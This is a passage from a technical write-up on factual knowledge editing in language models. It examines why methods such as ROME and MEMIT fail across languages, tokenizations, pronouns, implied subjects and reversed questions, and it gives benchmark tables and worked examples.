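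They attribute this order to how much the languages differ from English. The writing system could explain it equally well, because German uses the same alphabet as English and spells many names identically. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts, neither of which English uses. Verma and colleagues also cite *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024), which found that edits carry over better between languages with the same script. But script can't be the only factor, since on Qwen2.5 ROME scored higher in Chinese than in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet.

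Their success rates are on the lenient rule, under which the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. These are the results for English edits on CounterFact:

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

ROME's result in English is far below its usual score, possibly because the edit was at layer 20 instead of an early layer. AlphaEdit's results are easier to interpret. Its shares in the more distant languages are small, and its scores of 54 to 59 there are close to chance, since a model that hasn't learned a fact in Hindi would rate the new object as more likely about half the time.

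A poor match between keys is only part of the problem. Let r₁ be the correction that the English edit writes, r₂ the correction that an edit made in German would write, and s the share that the German key receives. The English edit supplies s × r₁ where the German prompt would need r₂, so the gap is

g = r₂ − s r₁

Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥. The relative size of the gap is then

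‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − s)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

A better key can reduce only the first term. Suppose r₁ and r₂ have the same length and an angle of 60° between them, so γ is 0.5 and the second term is 0.75. With a share of 0.4, the total is 0.76. Raising the share to 1 increases the total to 1, because the edit then overshoots along r₁ and still supplies nothing along r⊥.

They found that the second term was the larger obstacle across the models, languages and methods they tested. This agrees with *CLM-Bench* (2026), which had earlier observed that edits to the same fact in different languages point in nearly orthogonal directions. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to bring the keys of different languages closer together, the shares rose substantially, but the answers improved only partly.

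The problem may still be smaller than the gap suggests. Many different vectors can make a model give the same answer, so a German prompt might work with a value very different from the one a German edit would have found. Two English paraphrases of the same edit prompt could also lead to different corrections, and comparing those corrections would show how much of r⊥ is due to language. A more direct test would be to force the English value into the German prompt and see whether the model can use it.

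A weak match causes more trouble when many facts are written at once. In a batch, each name receives a share of its own correction and smaller shares of all the others. For MEMIT, Verma and colleagues found that the other shares combined were 4 to 5 times as large as the matching ones in German, and 8 to 20 times as large in Hindi and Urdu. This ratio grows with the number of facts even if each unwanted share is small, but the difference between the languages still shows how easily other corrections can outweigh the right one when the match is weak.

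### One name split into different tokens

The same name can also be tokenized in different ways. GPT-2's tokenizer gives a word a different token when a space precedes it. In a name with several tokens, such as "Space Needle", a missing space at the start changes the first token but usually not the last, "le". The key at "le" then changes only through what attention brings in from "Space". If the name is a single token, the missing space changes the token where the edit acts, and the tokenizer may split the name into several tokens.

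A name at the start of a text has no space before it, which can change how it is tokenized. If the name is a single token, the model can attend only to that token when processing it. ROME's key, by contrast, is an average over cases where the name follows other text.

These two keys can probably be very different. The faulty ROME code that ruined some models used both in one update, which divides by the whitened match between them. An enormous update therefore suggests that this match was close to zero, and that the edit would barely act on that name at the start of a text. A quick test is to put a neutral sentence in front of a failing prompt. Llama models are less prone to this problem because their tokenizers normally put a special marker before the first word.

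Changing a name's capitalization can change every token in it, so "space needle" or "SPACE NEEDLE" may share no tokens with the edit prompt. The effect of a misspelling depends on where it is. A wrong letter in "Space" can leave the last token, "le", intact, while one near the end of "Needle" can replace that token or add another.

The model can often recover the intended word in either case, but an edit in an early layer may act before the model does. A misspelled name usually still identifies the subject, so ROME's poor results on shuffled tokens are not a good estimate of how it would perform on misspellings.

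*Inside the LLM Word Factory* found a single direction in the early hidden states that predicted whether the model would successfully join a word's tokens. On natural text, the prediction had a 0.97 chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Measuring the same direction on misspelled names could show whether edits fail mainly when the model hasn't recognized the name.

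English possessives should have little effect on an edit. GPT-2's tokenizer separates "'s" from the word before it, so in "the Space Needle's location", the key at the subject's last token, "le", is the same as it would be without the ending. Tamayo and colleagues mention the pair "The CEO of Google is" and "Google's CEO is". If an edit works on the first prompt but fails on the second, the ending is an unlikely cause. The second prompt also puts "Google" at the start of the text, without the relation's words before it.

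Endings that become part of the word are more of a problem. The Slovene name for Slovenia is "Slovenija", but "in Slovenia" is "v Sloveniji", so the ending can change the last token. Czech, Russian and Turkish also add or change endings on names. They scored low for English edits on Qwen2.5, but so did Vietnamese, which has no such endings. Testing several forms of one name within a single language would separate the effect of endings from the others.

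### Finding the right token in code

Tokenization can also spoil the edit itself, because the software has to find the index of the last subject token in the prompt before it can write there. An error-prone shortcut is to tokenize the name alone, count its tokens, and add that number to the index at which the name starts.

Suppose a tokenizer keeps "Slovenia" whole after a space but splits it in two when it stands alone. In "The capital of Slovenia is", counting from 0, the name is token 3. A shortcut that finds the name's last token by counting the tokens in the standalone name gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, the position of "is". The edit then takes its key from the end of the prompt, where the key depends on the wording of the relation.

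Other mistakes can also put the edit at the wrong token. A marker at the start of the text shifts every index by one, and left padding in a batch can shift the indices by different amounts in different texts. A simple text search may find the wrong place if the name appears twice or inside a longer word.

Testing an edit on its own prompt may not reveal that the code has chosen the wrong subject token, because ROME optimizes v* for whichever token the code chose. In LLaDA-8B, edits at the first subject token did nearly as well on edit prompts as edits at the last, but clearly worse on paraphrases. If efficacy is high but paraphrase or neighborhood scores are unexpectedly poor, that is a reason to check the token index.

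A reliable check works on the full prompt:

1. Tokenize the whole prompt exactly as the model will receive it, including any markers or chat format.
2. Get the range of characters that each token covers, which many tokenizers can return, and choose the token that contains the last character of the name.
3. Decode the text up to and including that token. It should end with the complete name. Without that token, it should not.
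4. Repeat this for every random prefix used to compute the edited key.

The third step can fail when the tokenizer joins the end of the name to a punctuation mark. In that case, changing the edit prompt so that the name ends at a token boundary is safer. In Hindi or Chinese, a single character can be split into several tokens, and the code should choose the last one.

After the edit, one can also calculate the share at every token of the edit prompt. The share should be close to 1 at the last subject token. If it is highest at "of" or "is", the code made the edit at the wrong token.

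## Pronouns that stand for the subject

A pronoun shares no tokens with the name it replaces, and "it" can stand for any building, company or river. An edit can therefore work only if the text also names the subject. In "The Space Needle opened in 1962. It is located in the city of", the edited key can form at "le", the last token of the name, and the edit can insert "Paris" there. To complete the second sentence, the model has to take its answer from that earlier mention.

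Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, ran what seems to be the only published test that isolates pronouns. Each question followed a passage about the subject. Replacing the name in the question with a pronoun cut ROME's success rate from 55.7% to 21.3% and MEMIT's from 81.2% to 39.6%. The same change reduced recall of the old facts much less, so most of the loss probably comes from the edits rather than from how the model interprets the pronoun.

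### What the edited layer receives at "it"

A model starts with the same token vector for "it" whatever the word refers to, and only attention can add information about the Space Needle. If no attention head up to the edited layer has carried information from the name to "it", the key at "it" is the same as it would be if the previous sentence had named the Eiffel Tower. An edit then can't affect one case without affecting the other. If that key happened to match the edited key, the edit would make the model place anything called "it" in Paris.

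A model may link a pronoun to its name well after the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B continues sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They found an attention head at layer 13 of 28 that attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary". In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-2-7B, the same relative depth would be about layer 15, while edits usually stop at layer 8.

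This is only indirect evidence that the identity arrives too late. The model had to predict a pronoun, not recall a fact, and other heads could carry some of the same information earlier. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where they could best change which pronoun a model used for a person, such as a technician the text had called "they". The best layer was 14 in Qwen2.5-7B but 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 8 is still within MEMIT's usual range. Their task also runs in the opposite direction, from the person to the pronoun.

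Even if information about the subject reached the pronoun before the edited layer, that wouldn't be enough to trigger the edit. The model computes the edited key from the tokens of the subject's name, whereas the pronoun's key would depend on what an attention head copies from another sentence. Even two names for the same subject can have quite different keys. Nobody seems to have published the whitened similarity between a pronoun's key and the edited key.

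Sometimes the pronoun's token can't identify the subject at any layer. In "The Space Needle stands near the Museum of Pop Culture. It opened in 1962 and is located in the city of", only the year shows that "It" means the tower, and the year comes after the pronoun. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) found attention heads that carry information from such a clue to the possible referents. In a left-to-right model, that information can't change the key at "It".

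### Fetching the answer from an earlier mention

When the name does appear earlier, the new value is already in the hidden state at "le", and the prediction position can read it directly from there, so the edit doesn't need a matching key at the pronoun.

An experiment on copying names suggests that models read directly from the name. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question asking for the friend's name. "My friend" refers back to Einstein much as a pronoun would. When they blocked attention from the answer position to the name but left the other words readable, almost all the answers were wrong, so the model had not stored the name at the later words.

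The answer position gathered its information in the second half of the model's 36 layers, so an edit to an early layer can take effect well before then. When the words between the name and the answer position couldn't attend to the name, the model often failed to copy it exactly, and in two of the five templates it often gave a wrong answer. Restoring their attention at layers 5 and 6 alone repaired much of the damage, so later words take in useful information from a name quite early.

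But copying a name is easier than recalling a fact about it, and an edit might fail for two reasons even if the model finds the right mention. The first is that ROME never fits v* for a question that comes several sentences after the name, so later layers may not retrieve "Paris" from that distance.

The other reason is that attention might copy the tower's identity to "It" in the middle layers. The MLPs above the edited layer could then add the old information about Seattle at "It". ROME chose v* to outweigh those MLPs at "le", but v* may not outweigh them at "It".

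### How Ma and colleagues tested pronouns

Ma and colleagues edited one fact at a time in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, using the first 2,000 test records of CounterFact and of zsRE. Before each question they put one of two main kinds of context:

- about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia page, with the old answer removed
- a dialogue of three to five turns, which another language model wrote from that page

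They also made noisy versions by putting another subject's page in front or inserting a piece of unrelated dialogue. The question then either named the subject or replaced the name with a pronoun, which the model Vicuna-33B selected from a list. For example, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is" became "The language of it is".

An edit counted as successful if the new object appeared in the first sentence the model generated. Another measure was how often the old object appeared.

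| Model, dataset and context | ROME, name | ROME, pronoun | MEMIT, name | MEMIT, pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CounterFact, Wikipedia | 55.7 | 21.3 | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| 7B, CounterFact, dialogue | 56.7 | 27.1 | 81.6 | 44.7 |
| 13B, CounterFact, Wikipedia | 53.9 | 19.5 | 55.9 | 26.1 |
| 7B, zsRE, Wikipedia | 20.9 | 8.7 | 40.3 | 15.1 |
| 7B, zsRE, dialogue | 15.1 | 9.5 | 31.0 | 16.0 |

Using a pronoun for the subject lowered the success rate in every row, usually by half or more. The noisy versions made little further difference on CounterFact. For example, with another subject's page in front, ROME scored 20.2% and MEMIT 37.8% on pronouns in the 7B model.

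A page about the subject normally names it, so in most of these cases the edited key could have formed. The match may still have been imperfect, because Wikipedia pages often open with a fuller name than the one in the edit. The page on Manuel Roxas, for instance, begins with "Manuel Acuña Roxas".

### Separating the pronoun from the context

Without any context, ROME and MEMIT both scored 99.9% on the edit prompt. The drop from that figure to the pronoun scores overstates the pronoun's effect, because the added context also lowered the scores. On CounterFact with the 7B model, the Wikipedia context alone lowered ROME's score by 44.2 points, and the pronoun lowered it by another 34.4. For MEMIT, the context lowered the score by 18.7 points and the pronoun by another 41.6.

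Context can weaken an edit this much because it often contains clues to the old answer. For example, the passage on the Dehkhoda Dictionary leaves out "Persian" but mentions the University of Tehran. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, a single sentence of at most 20 words lowered MEMIT's success from about 91% to 69% when it contained a word closely tied to the old object, even though the prompt still named the subject.

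The pronoun questions might also be harder for any model, edited or not. Some are awkward, Vicuna may have generated some wrong pronouns, and "it" could refer to several things in a passage. Ma and colleagues don't report how the unedited models did on these questions, but a model edited with KN (Knowledge Neurons), one of the methods that failed, is a fair substitute. KN alters individual MLP units and produced the new object on only 2.3% of edit prompts, so a model edited with it should behave much like an unedited one unless the edit did other damage.

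After the Wikipedia text, that model gave the old object in 50.8% of cases when the question named the subject and in 43.3% when it used a pronoun. With the pronoun, the model therefore kept 85% of its successes on old facts, compared with 38% on ROME's new facts and 49% on MEMIT's. In the three other kinds of context, it kept 66% to 80% on old facts, 39% to 48% on ROME's, and 47% to 55% on MEMIT's. Some of the drop would occur with any fact, especially in dialogue, but it is clearly larger for edited facts.

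Many of the failed outputs contained neither the old object nor the new one. With ROME, this was true of at least 44% of the outputs on pronoun questions after the Wikipedia text, compared with at least 18% when the question named the subject.

### Methods that don't depend on the name's last token

Two other methods lost far less to the pronoun: IKE, which works through the prompt, and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains layer 21 to produce the new object. These are the results for the 7B model on CounterFact, with FT-M tested on 1,000 records instead of 2,000:

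| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Name after Wikipedia text | Pronoun after Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9 | 74.7 | 55.7 | 21.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 83.5 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 70.5 | 90.6 | 85.7 |

The contrast with FT-M, which succeeded, suggests that the model resolved the pronouns correctly and that ROME and MEMIT failed because they write at the last subject token. But FT-M may have succeeded without the model linking "it" to the subject.

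The pronoun questions keep the rest of the edit prompt word for word. Fine-tuning at layer 21 acts on every token, including the prediction position, where the model has already read "The language of it is". FT-M could simply have learned to answer "Russian" after those words. Its scores fit this explanation, since it did better on pronouns than on paraphrases, which change the relation's wording. ROME did better on paraphrases than on pronouns, as we would expect from a method whose key depends on the name.

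These results lack a control that asks the same pronoun question after a passage about a different subject. If FT-M also gives the new object there, its 85.7% score is partly due to a failure of specificity. IKE needs this control too, because it puts the new object in the prompt, and the model can repeat it without resolving the pronoun.

In a more direct check on ROME, Ma and colleagues had the edited model rewrite the question with the subject's name in place of the pronoun before answering. Success rose, which again suggests that the edit was present but the pronoun didn't activate it.

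### When the text never names the subject

If the text never names the subject, the model has no earlier mention to read from. "It is located in the city of" has no answer on its own, so the edit isn't at fault if the model doesn't produce "Paris". The failure matters when something outside the text identifies the subject, such as an earlier message that the software cut to save space.

SERAC, another method in Ma and colleagues' test, may have had this problem. It stores edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns one of them. After the Wikipedia text, it scored 70.9% with the name and 5.3% with a pronoun. The software cut long inputs from the beginning, so the classifier may sometimes have received the pronoun without the name.

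"I" and "you" cause the same problem in conversations. In an example from *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues took facts from a chat in which a woman called Caroline mentions "my home country, Sweden", and stored them in the model with "Caroline" as the subject. If she later asks "Which country did I move from?", her question doesn't contain her name, so the edit can act only if her name appears elsewhere in the prompt, such as in a label on her messages.

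A pronoun can also come before its name, as in "Although it opened in 1962, the Space Needle". The key at "it" can't depend on the name, because the model hasn't processed it yet, but the edit can still act at "le", the last token of the name, and affect anything that follows.

### Pronouns in longer conversations and texts

Later tests of edited models in dialogue and long-form text don't separate the effect of pronouns from other difficulties. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) had edited models write paragraphs and found little or no correlation between the results and those from the usual short tests. Pronouns could contribute to this mismatch, because a paragraph usually names its subject once or twice and then uses "she" or "it". The extra length or the model's own earlier mistakes could also contribute.

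*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) used three-turn conversations but varied only how the user challenged the edited opinion. Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 discuss 50 successfully edited facts with models edited by MEMIT. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to the old answer. GPT-4 was deliberately asking about related facts, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of pronouns either.

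A cleaner test would use a short passage that names the subject exactly as the edit did, followed by a question with either the name or a pronoun. Running both questions on the unedited model would show how much worse it recalls an ordinary fact when the question uses a pronoun. In the edited model, one could then undo the edit at the earlier mention only, by restoring the MLP's original output there. If the model stops answering "Paris", it was taking its answer from that mention. If the edited model fails the pronoun question even before this change, the next step would be to replace the MLP's output at "it" with v*.

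## Prompts that never name the subject

Suppose an edit changes Jeff Bezos's birthplace from Albuquerque to Paris. The model should then also complete "The founder of Amazon was born in the city of" with "Paris", but this prompt doesn't contain his name, from which the model could otherwise take the new value. The edit can take effect only if the model identifies Bezos early enough and its representation of him resembles the edited key.

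Edits rarely change the answer to prompts that never name the subject. In one test, after edits to its early layers, GPT-J gave the new answer to 3% to 5% of two-step questions that only implied the edited subject, compared with 43% to 64% of those that named it. Edits do even worse on reversed questions, such as "The iconic landmark in Paris is" after the Space Needle edit, but answering these requires an association that the edit never wrote.

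### Where a description becomes a subject

In "The founder of Amazon was born in the city of", the first token that can represent Bezos is "Amazon", because attention there can draw on "The founder of". In "Amazon's founder was born in", that token is "founder". In "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair", the description is complete only at "Fair", although a model might infer which tower it is a little sooner.

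Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer at which this happens in unedited models. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon from the song before it can answer "Yoko Ono". They copied hidden states from these prompts into another prompt that makes the model describe an entity, and noted the first layer whose state made it name Lennon. They excluded questions that the model could still answer when the song or "the performer of" was removed, since it might be guessing the answer.

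The table gives the average layer at which each piece of information first became readable, for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Number of layers | Implied subject, end of the description | Implied subject, end of the prompt | Answer, end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
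| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |

Edits to Llama 3 8B often use layers 4 to 8, so Bezos would typically become readable at "Amazon" just after the last edited layer. Attention in each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so if the model identifies Bezos at layer 9, no token in the prompt, even a later one, can use that result in the edited layers.

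These averages are rough and cover only the cases in which the subject became readable. At the end of the description, that was 46% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 75% for Pythia 6.9B. The method tried each state at every layer of the other prompt and took three samples each time, so it can pick up faint traces of a subject.

In Pythia, the subject can often be read from the hidden state early enough for an edit at around layer 6 to act on it. But the edited key comes from the tokens of "Jeff Bezos", and the key at "Amazon" still depends heavily on the word "Amazon". A hidden state might therefore lead the model to name Bezos in another prompt but produce a key that receives only a small share of the correction.

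### Descriptions in RippleEdits

RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that also tests aliases, includes descriptions of this kind. After changing the musician Prince's siblings, it asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which was Prince's label. A companion test names Prince and asks something about the new sibling, such as their profession. These are the average accuracies for GPT-2 XL across the benchmark's three subsets:

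| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the edited subject and asks about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Prompt describes the edited subject through another entity | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Surprisingly, ROME and MEMIT do about as well on descriptions as on the companion test. But the tests differ in more than whether they name the subject, because the companion test also requires the model to know another fact about the new object.

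The description scores may also be too high. The scoring is as lenient as it was for aliases, and Cohen and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models would pass by chance. MEMIT scored 21.2% on well-known subjects but 46% to 50% on the other two subsets. When the subject is obscure, a correct answer before the edit is more likely to be a lucky guess, so the model may not need to identify the subject to answer these questions. The 21.2% score is therefore probably the better guide.

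Some successes may also come from poor specificity. If "Paisley Park Records" has a key somewhat like Prince's, the edit could act on the label's name directly, without the model retrieving the fact that Prince founded it.

Larger models can connect a description to a named person when the prompt includes the name. GPT-3 scored between 65.6% and 91.3% on the description test when the prompt began by stating the new fact, which includes the subject's name.

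### Tracing the implied subject

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares how GPT-J recalls a fact when the prompt names the subject and when it only implies it. For example, "The capital of Spain is" names Spain, while a question about the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship makes Spain an intermediate answer.

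They first applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at the prediction position after each layer, to see which words it made most likely. When the prompt only implied the subject, the signal for the subject peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, the signal for the subject had no clear peak before the answer began to emerge, as expected if the model retrieves the fact at the name's token.

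To test whether the implied subject affects the answer, they altered the hidden state at the prediction position just enough that it no longer favored the subject's name. At layers 17 to 19, this lowered the answer's probability, while doing the same with an unrelated word had no clear effect. In a similar test on the MLPs, the effect appeared at layers 17 to 21. They concluded that GPT-J looks up facts about implied subjects in these deeper MLPs, well above layers 3 to 8, which editing methods usually change.

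The location of these effects is more convincing than their size. Altering the hidden state lowered the answer's probability by about 2.5 percentage points at most. In the MLP test, the drop was only a few millionths, partly because the test measured it on a single layer's output. The experiments suggest that the lookup happens late but don't show how much of the answer these MLPs supply.

Biran and colleagues' results also suggest the route varies. In Llama 3 8B, Llama-2-13B and Llama 3 70B, the answer became readable at the end of the prompt earlier on average than the implied subject did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove the order in any one case. But these models may often find the answer at the end of the description and pass on only that answer. An edit in the early layers would usually miss the subject on either route.

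### How often edits work when the subject is implied

Zhang and colleagues then edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, and asked two kinds of two-step question. For an edit to Spain's capital, one kind asks for the mayor of the capital of Spain, so the prompt names the edited subject. The other asks for the capital of the country where Barcelona is, so the model has to identify Spain first. The table shows how often the unedited model gave the old answer and the edited model gave the new one:

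| Prompt format and model | Subject named | Subject implied |
|---|---|---|
| Question, unedited | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Question, edited | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Sentence to complete, unedited | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Sentence to complete, edited | 43.4 | 4.6 |

The unedited model finds the two kinds of question similarly hard, so the difficulty of two-step questions can't explain the gap after editing.

The scores for implied subjects also include questions that GPT-J couldn't answer before the edit. If the edited model succeeded only on prompts the unedited model could answer, its success rate on those prompts would be about 7% for questions and 25% for sentence completions. RippleEdits also uses sentence completions and counts only those the unedited model could answer, so the 25% is the better comparison. It is close to MEMIT's 21.2% for well-known subjects, although the models and methods differ.

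Longer questions give a similar picture. Zhang and colleagues tested editors on MQuAKE-3K, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions that take two to four steps and depend on one or more edited facts. The examples in the prompt showed GPT-J how to write out each step before answering. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | All questions | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
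| Unedited model, old answers | 42.8 | 48.9 | 30.7 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| MEND | 11.5 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| PMET | 17.0 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 18.1 | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 |

These scores combine named and implied subjects. When the edited facts came at the end of the chain and the model answered without writing out the steps, a model edited with PMET gave the new answer to 6.5% of questions. The unedited model gave the new answer to 7.0%, so the edits brought no measurable gain. The share of old answers fell only from 44.3% to 41.9%.

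### Does the edit come too early, or is there a second copy?

These failures have two common explanations. One is that the model identifies the subject only after the edited layers have run. The other is that the model stores the fact more than once and answers questions with an implied subject from a copy that the edit didn't change.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Timing explains why the edit fails, but not where the old answer comes from. If the model identifies Bezos at layer 9 and then answers "Albuquerque", the information about his birthplace must come from above layer 9.

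That later source could still be the model's only copy of the fact. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an early edit may override information the model retrieves later, so the success of the edit on "Jeff Bezos was born in" doesn't show that an early copy existed.

Biran and colleagues found evidence that the layer at which information becomes available matters even in unedited models. They took two-step questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This suggests that earlier layers can sometimes supply a fact that later layers can't.

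However, the test was lenient. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair counted as a repair. Some repairs may be due to luck or to running part of the computation twice.

If late copies exist for some facts but not others, RippleEdits' filter makes the editor's task harder. When a prompt only implies its subject, the questions the unedited model can answer tend to be about facts it can retrieve late, so the old answer can compete with the edit.

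Zhang and colleagues also tried editing both early and deep layers, which raised multi-step accuracy. This result fits both explanations, because such an edit reaches the stage where the subject is known and may also change a late copy.

Another of their results is hard to explain in either of these ways. When GPT-J writes out its steps, it should name the intermediate subject, as in "The capital of Spain is", and an early edit should then work. But for edited facts at the end of the chain, writing out the steps raised PMET's score only from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the model still gave the old answer 43.2% of the time. The model may have used a different name for the subject, or the long series of examples before it may have weakened the edit. Checking the written steps would show whether the name appeared and whether the new fact followed it.

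Copying states back to earlier layers could also help to separate the explanations in an edited model. One would take the state at "Amazon" from a layer where Bezos is readable, put it back at the same token below the edited layer, and measure the share of the correction that it receives:

- A high share and the answer "Paris" would point to timing.
- A high share and the answer "Albuquerque" would mean that later layers still outweigh the edit, perhaps because of a second copy.
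- If the share stays low, the model's representation of "the founder of Amazon" doesn't produce Bezos's key even when it arrives in time.

### A controlled study of storage

It is hard to tell how many copies of a fact a pretrained model has. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on about 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions made from them. Some models were ordinary 12-layer transformers, and others ran the same three layers four times. Niu built both types with and without a shared memory, which the model reads at three points using the same weights each time.

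Niu then changed the fact needed for the first step of a question. When the direct question gave the new answer, Niu checked whether the two-step answer changed to match. The table gives the range over five training runs:

| Model | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Three layers, run four times | 4–30% | 78–92% |

The ordinary models had probably memorized many of the two-step answers as separate facts, so they could answer without using the edited fact. None of the five learned to answer new combinations of facts. Identifying the subject too late doesn't explain their failure, because the questions name the edited subject.

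A pretrained model may also have seen the birthplace of "the founder of Amazon" in its training text often enough to answer without first identifying Bezos, so an edit to his birthplace can fail to change the answer. However, memorized combinations can't be the only obstacle, since the models with repeated layers did learn to combine facts in new ways and the edits still rarely changed their answers to prompts that used a description.

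The shared memory seems to help because it makes the same stored fact available at several depths. Niu found that, for each tested fact, the models with repeated layers and a memory used the same part of the memory whether the fact answered a direct question or the second step of a longer one. Editing that part should therefore also work when the subject is only implied, but Niu edited only first-step facts and didn't test this.

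The near-zero results don't apply directly to pretrained models. GPT-J often gave the new answer to two-step questions when the edited fact came first. Niu's edits were also simpler than ROME's, because they pushed the output towards the new answer's word instead of searching for a value that later layers could use. The study shows that shared storage can let edits carry over, but not how often edits fail in large models because they lack it.

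### Reversed questions

In a reversed question, such as "The iconic landmark in Paris is", the subject is the answer. No token in the prompt names the subject, and it becomes available only when the model is about to produce it.

The edit has nothing to act on when a prompt never names the subject. Meng and colleagues noted that the reverse direction needs its own edit, with a key from "Paris" and a value for the tower.

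Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to measure this. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reversed question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original answer, here London, so every method starts from zero. A second test asks a yes-or-no question, "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

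| Method | Edit prompt | Reversed question | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| MEND | 84.4 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, ROME and MEMIT also answered fewer than 0.3% of the reversed questions correctly. For most methods, the probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell after the edit, as one would expect if the edit didn't trigger.

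The yes-or-no questions are easier to explain because they name the edited subject. In "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", the edit can act at "Paris" and supply the information that Paris is England's capital. But the right answer in this test is always "yes", so a model that became more inclined to say "yes" would also score higher. Adding comparable questions whose answer is "no" would separate these effects.

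Reversed questions are weak evidence about the write position, because fine-tuning and MEND, which don't tie the new fact to the last subject token, failed on them just as completely. Unedited models have the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A". Moving the edit to another token of "Paris is the capital of" would not by itself create the missing association from England to Paris.

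IKE did much better because the prompt contains the new answer, but it still succeeded only about half the time. In most of the failures on Llama 3 8B, the model gave the original answer.

Guo and colleagues write a separate edit for reversed questions in diffusion models, and it takes its key from the new object. On BAKE, the share of reversed questions answered correctly rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B.

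They attribute the failure in ordinary models to left-to-right attention, which provides no suitable key on the object's side of the original sentence. That makes it harder to edit a fact in both directions from one sentence, but an editor can still write a reversed sentence and compute a second edit from it.

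## Extending an edit to more ways of referring to the subject

If an edit fails because the prompt refers to the subject in another way, one can extend it in three ways while still writing at the last subject token. One can make a separate edit for each additional name, train a small module that moves the keys of other names towards the edited key, or rewrite the prompt to include the edited name.

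Separate edits work well for names that someone can list in advance. The module also helps with some unlisted names, but it can spread the edit to other subjects. Pronouns need rewriting.

We can use one example for all three, the edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica but fails for "Republic of Slovenia". Suppose the keys are again (2, 1) for "Slovenia", (2, −0.5) for "Republic of Slovenia", and (1.2, 1) for Slovakia. As before, the old answer starts 3 logits ahead and the full correction adds 8, so the edit works for Slovenia, fails for the alias, and wrongly changes Slovakia.

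### A separate edit for each name

To make separate edits, one puts each name into the edit prompt, computes a key and a value for it, and writes the pairs one after another with ROME or together with MEMIT. In the example, an edit for "Republic of Slovenia" has to add 6 logits to give "Antarctica" a lead of 5. The share of this second correction that any key receives is

s₂(k) = (0.5k₁ − 0.5k₂) / 1.25

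| Name in the prompt | Lead after the first edit | Share of the second correction | Lead after both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 5.0 | 0.40 | 7.4 |
| Republic of Slovenia | −1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Slovakia | 3.4 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

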